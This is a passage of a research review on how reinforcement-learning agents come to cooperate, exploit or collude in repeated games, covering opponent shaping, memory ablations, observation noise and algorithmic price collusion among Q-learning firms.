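A learner still has to find such a strategy. There are 16 deterministic strategies that choose a move based on the last round, and 65,536 that use the last two. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) studies two-round strategies that are stable when both players learn, meaning that a learner facing one of them has no better reply than the same strategy. As with the folk theorem, we can infer little from this stability about whether two learners that start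 with other strategies will come to play these.

Training against a large collection of opponents is another way to find strategies with long memories. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to train strategies for the Axelrod library, a software collection of players for this game, some of which remember only one round and others the whole game. Most of the trained strategies use many rounds of memory, and Harper and colleagues claim they include the best performers known at the time.

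A long memory should help in such a tournament, because a player can use the opening rounds to work out which kind of opponent it faces. But the trained strategies also differ from their rivals in having been optimised for tournament play, so their success doesn't show how much the longer memory helped. A high score can come from exploiting weak opponents as well as from cooperating with good ones.

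### Memory that lasts beyond one game

Most recurrent agents clear their internal state at the end of each episode. If the co-player learns between episodes, such an agent can respond to what the co-player is doing now but can't see how the co-player has changed. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) distinguish memory of what happened within the current episode, which they call "history", from memory of what happened across earlier episodes, which they call "context".

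Their method, Shaper, trains an agent for opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what a co-player learns. The agent plays a long series of episodes, called a trial, against an ordinary learner that updates its policy after every episode. The agent's recurrent network keeps its internal state throughout the trial. Its weights change only after the trial ends, to increase its reward over the whole trial, including later episodes, when the co-player has learned from earlier ones.

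Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with two other shaping methods. The Good Shepherd has no memory of its own, although in the matrix game its observation includes both players' last moves. MFOS remembers the current episode and a summary of the previous one. The table shows each method's average reward against ordinary learners in two games.

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma: agent, co-player | Grid version: agent, co-player |
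|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| MFOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. More memory increased the shaping agent's reward in this game, but at the co-player's expense. The Good Shepherd and its co-player together lost 2.3 per round, while Shaper and its co-player lost 2.9. Shaper had learned to make the other player cooperate while mostly defecting itself.

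The grid version is a better test of memory because agents can see only part of the map. They collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on an 8-by-8 grid, and the mix an agent has collected sets its probability of cooperating when two agents interact. Each agent sees only its own collection until they interact, and afterward the game briefly shows both.

Shaper produced the highest joint reward in this game, at 43.9, but the Good Shepherd reached 40.5 without memory. Two ordinary learners earned only 11.1 between them, even though they had recurrent networks. Most of the improvement therefore came from training an agent on the long-run effects its behaviour has on a learning co-player. The methods differ in other ways, so the remaining gap between Shaper and the Good Shepherd doesn't precisely measure what memory contributed.

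Khan and colleagues tested memory more directly by clearing Shaper's internal state between episodes. In one experiment the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, so the best response was to stop teaching it and exploit whatever policy it had reached. Shaper earned −0.8 per round in the prisoner's dilemma with its full memory and −1.25 without memory of earlier episodes.

They repeated the test in matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. When each episode lasted two rounds, Shaper earned 0.5 per round with its full memory and nothing when Khan and colleagues cleared it between episodes. When each episode lasted 100 rounds, it earned 0.5 either way. A hundred rounds gave the agent enough time to work out the co-player's current policy afresh. (The results table labels the restricted agent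 as lacking history, but the text explains that it lacked context.)

These ablations show that memory can help an agent influence or exploit a learner. They don't show that memory promotes cooperation, since the first ablation rewarded exploitation and players in matching pennies have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Memory made little difference in Coins, where the current state often reveals past acts. For example, when both agents and a coin share a square, both agents very likely went for the previous coin there, so one of them was taking a coin of the other's colour. The Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper in this game, even though it couldn't remember a defection.

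Memory mattered more when shaping agents met each other. Khan and colleagues paired agents that had been trained against ordinary learners and had them play the grid game without further weight updates. Two Shaper agents earned 16.5 each, about three times what two ordinary learners earned, while two Good Shepherd agents earned nothing. The Shaper agents had memory and could adjust to an unfamiliar partner during the trial, but the Good Shepherd agents could only repeat a fixed policy.

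### The same memory with different partners

Shaper trained only with ordinary learners. Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents that can track each other's learning with one another. Their recurrent agents remembered the actions from a whole series of episodes, while the ordinary learners in the group remembered only those from the current episode. Agents were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's behaviour.

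In a mixed group, the long-memory agents exploited ordinary learners and cooperated with each other. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the ordinary learners, the long-memory agents defected against each other, even though their networks and memory were unchanged.

Ordinary learners matter because the long-memory agent can observe how they respond to incentives. If the agent rewards cooperation, an ordinary learner cooperates more in later episodes, which raises the agent's return and gives it a reason to abandon permanent defection. The agent first learns extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner but keeps most of the benefit for the agent.

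Extortion works less well against another extorting agent. Each rewards the other for being more cooperative, and both learn to cooperate. In a group of only long-memory agents, no agent visibly learns from one episode to the next. An agent that starts by defecting therefore gets no evidence that rewarding cooperation would change its partner's behavior.

Meulemans and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier analysis with policies that depended only on the last round. They calculated the learning updates exactly, which requires knowing the co-player's parameters. Mixed groups learned to cooperate, and groups without ordinary learners stayed in mutual defection. Memory length and the mix of partners both varied across the two experiments, but only the mix determined whether the agents cooperated.

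The long memory was still useful, because it let agents recognise their partners and track how those partners were learning without access to the partners' parameters. But the learning rule had to use the memory properly. An ordinary learner typically updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel. If the batch contains 100 games, one act in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on the learner's next update that it would have if that game were the only one, but the updated policy then affects all 100 games that follow.

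A rule that counts only the consequences within one game misses nearly all of this effect. Meulemans and colleagues' rule adds them up across the batch. When they trained the same network with the MFOS rule, or with a version of their own rule that ignored the batch, the whole group defected.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in CleanUp-lite, where an agent can temporarily freeze the other by "zapping" it. When trained in a mixed group, the long-memory agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. They also zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly. This extends the result beyond games in which cooperation is a single move, although the experiment used only five random seeds.

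### Learning about a partner within one game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* examines whether agents need to remember earlier episodes. Its agents used a gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. Each network took in the observations, actions and rewards from one 100-round game at a time and carried no memory into the next.

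The agents could still adapt during a game through in-context learning, which means changing behaviour in response to the history so far while the network's weights stay fixed. A partner can influence this learning within one game, just as Shaper influences a co-player's weight updates between games.

Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with fixed, randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experiment used two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the game and then simulates 15 rounds ahead to compare actions.

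Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. Playing against the random opponents rewarded them for working out whom they were playing and adapting. It can't have taught them to cooperate simply by rewarding cooperation, because with the game's payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, always cooperating beats always defecting in the long run against only about 7% of opponents drawn in this way.

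*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* examines how this leads to cooperation in three stages:

1. Agents trained only against the random opponents learned to identify each opponent's policy during a game and move towards the best reply.
2. New agents trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it. They made cooperation its best reply and took the larger share of the reward.
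3. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through changes to their weights.

The final stage was less reliable with A2C. The extorting agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later switched to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. In the full mixed group, agents trained with both methods settled on cooperation across ten seeds.

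Two further experiments kept the recurrent network but changed what the agents had to learn. In one, the agents trained only with another learner and ended in mutual defection. For predictive policy improvement, this experiment also changed the pretraining data, which had previously been games between random opponents. A2C agents had no pretraining and also ended in mutual defection, so the change of training partners was probably the main cause.

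In the other experiment, the random opponents remained, but each agent knew from the start of a game whether it faced a learner or a random opponent. If the opponent was random, the agent also received that opponent's exact probabilities. The agents again ended in mutual defection, although they had the same memory as before and more information.

This is probably because the label made it unnecessary to learn from the partner's behaviour. An agent could look up its best reply to a known opponent and use a separate policy of constant defection against fellow learners. Without the label, it had to allow for the possibility that an unknown partner's behaviour might make it worth changing its own. It therefore responded to other learners too, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

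## Does seeing less always reduce cooperation?

Agents sometimes cooperate less when they know more about their partners. Several other results also seem to contradict the idea that poor observation leads to defection. In some, the agents couldn't see which game they were playing, which is different from not seeing what the co-player did. In others, the agents settled on a cooperative outcome even though defection wasn't reliably punished.

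### Not knowing which game it is

Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, studied two Q-learners that played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt each round, with equal probability. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Each agent received a signal of which game it was in, and the signal was wrong with probability ν.

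A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments* (2022), lists the payoffs. The last column gives their average.

| Outcome for the agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 | −1 |
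| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ν = 0.5 the signal carries no information, so each agent in effect plays the average of the two games. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 4, which is less than the 5 from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, the average game is a stag hunt.

Less noise can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the co-player always cooperates and the agent's signal indicates a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains 1 if the signal is right, which has probability 1 − ν, and loses 3 if the game is really a stag hunt, which has probability ν. The expected gain from defecting is 1 − 4ν, which is negative once ν exceeds 1/4, so two agents that always cooperate are then in equilibrium.

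Barfuss and Mann ran a deterministic version of Q-learning, which replaces individual random updates with their average, from 100 random starting policies at each level of observation noise. Without noise, the agents defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the stag hunt, earning 2.5 per round on average. A little noise lowered this to about 2, because the agents sometimes defected in the stag hunt by mistake. Above a critical noise level, mutual defection remained stable, but a new stable outcome also appeared in which both agents cooperated whatever the signal and earned 5.

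Barfuss and Mann plot this transition without stating the critical noise level. It is somewhat higher than 1/4 for learners, because they don't start out facing a constant cooperator. A co-player that defects whenever its signal indicates a prisoner's dilemma will sometimes defect in a stag hunt too, which makes cooperation less attractive. Against such a co-player, cooperating on the same signal lowers the average payoff by (1 − 2ν)². The loss is 0.25 at ν = 0.25 but only 0.04 at ν = 0.4, so a little exploration can move the agents to cooperation at high noise levels. In a solution of the learning equations with these payoffs and Barfuss and Mann's exploration setting, constant cooperation becomes stable at ν ≈ 0.27, and the outcome with a payoff of about 2 disappears at ν ≈ 0.36. This fits their observation that outcomes with payoffs of 0, about 2 and 5 are all stable over a small range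 of noise levels.

The examples in *Uncertain Social Dilemma*, from the documentation for the Barfuss lab's pyCRLD software, are consistent with these figures. With the same payoffs and a slightly different learning method, noise of 0.2 changed the dynamics very little, but noise of 0.45 had a clear effect.

The benefit depends on both agents being uncertain. When only agent 2 received noisy signals, it learned to always cooperate at high noise levels, while agent 1 kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Assuming the agents cooperate wherever cooperation is stable, the payoffs imply the following averages:

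| Who can tell the games apart | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Only agent 1 | 5.5 | 2 |

Whether agents should find out which game they are playing is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gains by finding out, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither can. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to regulate the flow of information, since competing individuals are unlikely to evolve to stay ignorant.

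This cooperation doesn't involve reciprocity, because the agents chose their actions from the current signal alone and could not respond to anything the co-player had done earlier. Their actions also didn't influence which game came next. Noise made them cooperate by removing the immediate gain from defecting, and hiding the co-player's actions would not remove that gain.

### When information about the game helps

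A small change to the payoffs reverses the result. Suppose exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma earns 9 instead of 6. Defecting against a cooperator then earns an average of 5.5 across the two games, more than the 5 for mutual cooperation, so agents that can't tell the games apart defect in both and earn 0. Agents that can tell them apart still cooperate in the stag hunt and average 2.5. With the other payoffs unchanged, being unable to tell the games apart helps only if exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma earns less than 8.

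*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) studies a wider class of games, in which the players' choices can change the state of the environment. It found that cooperation evolved in some of these games only if players had precise information about the state, but was most common in others when they had none.

The effect can also change direction as information improves. In *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar analysed firms that receive noisy private signals about their customers' preferences. Better signals made it easier for the firms to keep prices high together up to a certain precision, and harder beyond it.

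A perfectly rational agent acting alone can't be worse off with more information, because it can ignore whatever it doesn't need. Barfuss and Mann attribute this result to Blackwell, but found that it doesn't always hold for an agent that is still learning. In a task where a single agent harvests a renewable resource, most coarser views of the remaining stock led to lower rewards. A few raised the average reward by about 1%, and most made learning about 10% faster. The more successful coarse views made the agent harvest as if it were more patient than its discount factor implied.

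### Firms that see only a noisy price

Hiding a co-player's actions tests more directly whether reciprocity survives poor observation. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) gave two Q-learning firms a version of Green and Porter's cartel problem. In each period, each firm sees only the previous period's price and chooses one of 15 output levels between 70 and 105. The price is a random demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the firms' total output.

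Production is free. If each firm does what is best for itself in a single period, both produce 100 and earn 10,000 on average. If they maximise their joint profit, both produce 75 and earn 11,250. The price is then 160 when demand is high and 140 when it is low. If a firm secretly raises its output to 95 when demand is high, the price falls from 160 to 140, which the other firm could mistake for low demand. But if demand is low, the price falls to 120, which low demand alone could not explain. The variation in demand therefore hides only some defections.

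Calzolari and colleagues ran each of 1,000 sessions until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They report profits on a scale where 0% is the one-period equilibrium and 100% is full collusion.

| What each firm sees | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' previous outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Previous price only | 90% | 76% |

With random demand, firms that saw only the price still gained 76% of the extra profit available from colluding. Calzolari and colleagues attribute a loss of about 9 percentage points to imperfect monitoring, after allowing for the effect of random demand. When they used five demand levels between 250 and 350 and a wider range of outputs, firms that saw only the price gained 72%, compared with 84% for firms that saw outputs. Adding competitors to the original design also reduced the gain, to 73% with three firms and 67% with four.

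When demand was constant, the firms colluded more if they saw only the price. The price then revealed total output exactly, so a firm that could not see the individual outputs lost little information and had far fewer situations to learn about. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that the firms therefore explored each situation more, or that simpler strategies helped them coordinate. Calzolari and colleagues also found that a three-period memory lowered the gain under random demand to 65%.

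To see how the firms maintained these profits, the researchers examined their learned strategies. On average, a firm produced more after a lower price. The increase was small enough that the price partly recovered in the next period, so the next increase was smaller, and so on until both firms returned to their usual output. Firms with only one period of memory could therefore carry out punishments that lasted several periods.

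The researchers also forced one firm to raise its output for one period. The other firm responded by producing more, and then both gradually returned to their previous levels. As in Green and Porter's equilibrium, low demand could also trigger punishment when no firm had cheated.

The average response looks like reciprocity under poor monitoring, but individual strategies varied considerably from session to session. Calzolari and colleagues say that averaging removes much of the noise, so a clear average response doesn't establish that each pair of firms had a strategy that could deter defection.

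### Do high prices prove that firms punish?

Calzolari and colleagues acknowledge that firms may hold back because they expect punishment, or because they have failed to find a better strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) later tested the second possibility by recreating a related pricing experiment that the same four economists had published in 2020. Two firms choose from 15 prices, and both see the previous prices exactly, so noise can't be the reason if they lack a punishment strategy.

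The auditors trained 1,024 pairs and then froze their policies. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price was 0.67. They first repeated the standard test for punishment by forcing one firm to cut its price for one period. Its rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both firms returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The auditors then ran five more tests.

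| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response depend on the kind of deviation? | Force a price increase instead of a cut | The rival still cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Do firms respond to a threat? | Match each firm with a grim-trigger player that starts by cooperating | 77% undercut it within four periods |
| Do firms reply sensibly to other prices? | Compare their replies with the most profitable one-period replies | The average correlation was only 0.18 |
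| Is the return to high prices a special response? | Start each pair from every possible combination of prices | In 914 pairs, every start led to the same price pattern |
| Could the firms have represented punishment? | Write punishing strategies by hand in the same format | They worked as intended |

The first result is a strong reason not to call the response reciprocity. After an undercut, the rival's price fell to about 1.47 on average, and after an increase to the monopoly price it fell to about 1.51. A reciprocating firm would reward a more cooperative price, or at least wouldn't treat it much like defection. This result alone doesn't rule out deterrence, because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept, an equilibrium strategy may punish any departure from an agreed price, including an increase.

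The fourth test shows that a return to high prices is poor evidence of punishment, because these firms would have returned from any starting point. But it doesn't rule out punishment, because some reciprocal strategies have the same property. Two win-stay lose-shift players in a prisoner's dilemma also return to mutual cooperation from every starting point, and they do punish defection.

The clearest evidence about deterrence comes from calculating what a firm could have earned by deviating. A single undercut followed by a return to the old strategy was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the 2020 study had also found. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each firm's best plan against its rival's fixed strategy, that plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best reply, and both firms were doing so in only one pair.

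The learned responses therefore discouraged a brief deviation but not a well-planned one. Most firms kept prices high because they had not found the more profitable plan. The auditors also trained five pairs under the original study's stopping rule. The available gain was smaller for these pairs, at 10.4%.

Re-matching gave further evidence that the firms had not learned a general strategy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen firms from different training runs, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calzolari and colleagues had let their noisy-price firms keep learning after re-matching, and the profit gain fell from 75% to about 40%, then recovered to more than 60% within a few thousand periods. The recovery shows that the firms could adapt quickly to a new rival, but the initial fall suggests that much of their coordination depended on their original partner.

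### Never learning that defection pays

In *Learning to Charge More* (2026; earlier version 2025), Chica, Guo and Lerman prove that high prices can persist because of gaps in what Q-learners have tried. The firms in their model use lookup tables and see all the previous period's prices. These firms experiment for a limited time, then always choose the price with the highest estimated value.

Suppose, for example, that two learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They start with every estimate at zero and happen to cooperate every time while they are experimenting. Each keeps earning 3, so its estimate for cooperating becomes positive while its estimate for defecting stays at zero. Once they stop experimenting, both cooperate forever and never discover that defecting would have earned 5. If they had happened to defect every time instead, they would have defected forever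 for the same reason.

Chica and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability of this outcome for any number of firms and any finite set of prices. The bound is positive, but it comes from the single case in which every firm chooses the high price in every period of experimentation. With two firms and 15 prices, the chance of this in the first period alone is 1 in 225. The proof therefore shows that firms can reach high prices without punishment, but it doesn't explain how often they do so in simulations where they experiment for many periods.

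They test for punishment by examining the strategy that the learned table produces. It may be what they call naive collusion, which contains no punishment and is generally not an equilibrium, or a grim-trigger strategy, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Both strategies can produce the same high price, so only the firms' responses to other prices would show which one they had learned.

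### Cooperation between learners with no memory

Even learners that can't condition on each other's actions sometimes cooperate. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studied Q-learners that keep one estimate for each action and have no information about past play. Their owners choose how often the learners explore. Conjeaud proved that in every equilibrium of the owners' choices, both owners earn more than they would from permanent mutual defection.

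This is surprising because a memoryless Q-learner that plays against a fixed tit-for-tat player eventually learns to defect. Here, however, both agents are learning, and each updates only its estimate for the action it just took. Suppose both have been defecting and earning 1 each, while their estimates for cooperating are still 2. When their estimates for defecting fall below 2, both switch to cooperating. They then earn 3 each, and their estimates for defecting stay low because they rarely try it.

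Eventually, one of them explores defection often enough to learn that it earns 5 and begins to exploit the other. The exploited learner earns 0, so it soon stops cooperating too. Both then earn 1 until their estimates for defecting fall again. In Conjeaud's simulations, some settings produced this kind of alternation between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with periods of exploitation in between.

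One way to test this explanation is to let the learners update their estimates for actions they didn't take. Conjeaud reports that Banchio and Mantegazza proved that this prevents collusion. The extra updates give the learners more information about what defection would earn, but don't reduce their ability to punish, because they had no punishing strategy.

The cooperation may also be fragile. Conjeaud's result assumes that the learners keep exploring at a constant rate. According to Conjeaud, Dolgopolov proved that if such learners explore at random and exploration becomes vanishingly rare, mutual defection is the only outcome that is stable in the long run.

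### Which of these cases are reciprocity?

Barfuss and Mann's agents cooperated because uncertainty changed the one-round incentives, and the firms in Chica and colleagues' zero-start example cooperated because they never learned about the gain from defecting. Neither outcome requires an agent to respond to a co-player's defection. Conjeaud's learners are closer to reciprocity, since an exploited learner eventually stops cooperating. But it stops because its estimates change over many rounds. Its policy at any given moment can't distinguish a co-player that has just cooperated from one that has just defected.

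The noisy-price firms are the only learners among these cases that may have developed reciprocity despite poor monitoring. They produced more after low prices, and within the range of prices they usually encountered, their average strategy was also to produce less after higher ones. The visible-price firms, by contrast, responded to a price increase much as they did to a cut. However, Calzolari and colleagues forced only increases in output and didn't calculate the best deviation against each firm's learned strategy. Forcing a cut in output and making that calculation for each pair of firms would show whether the noisy-price firms rewarded restraint and deterred defection, or had simply failed to find a more profitable strategy.
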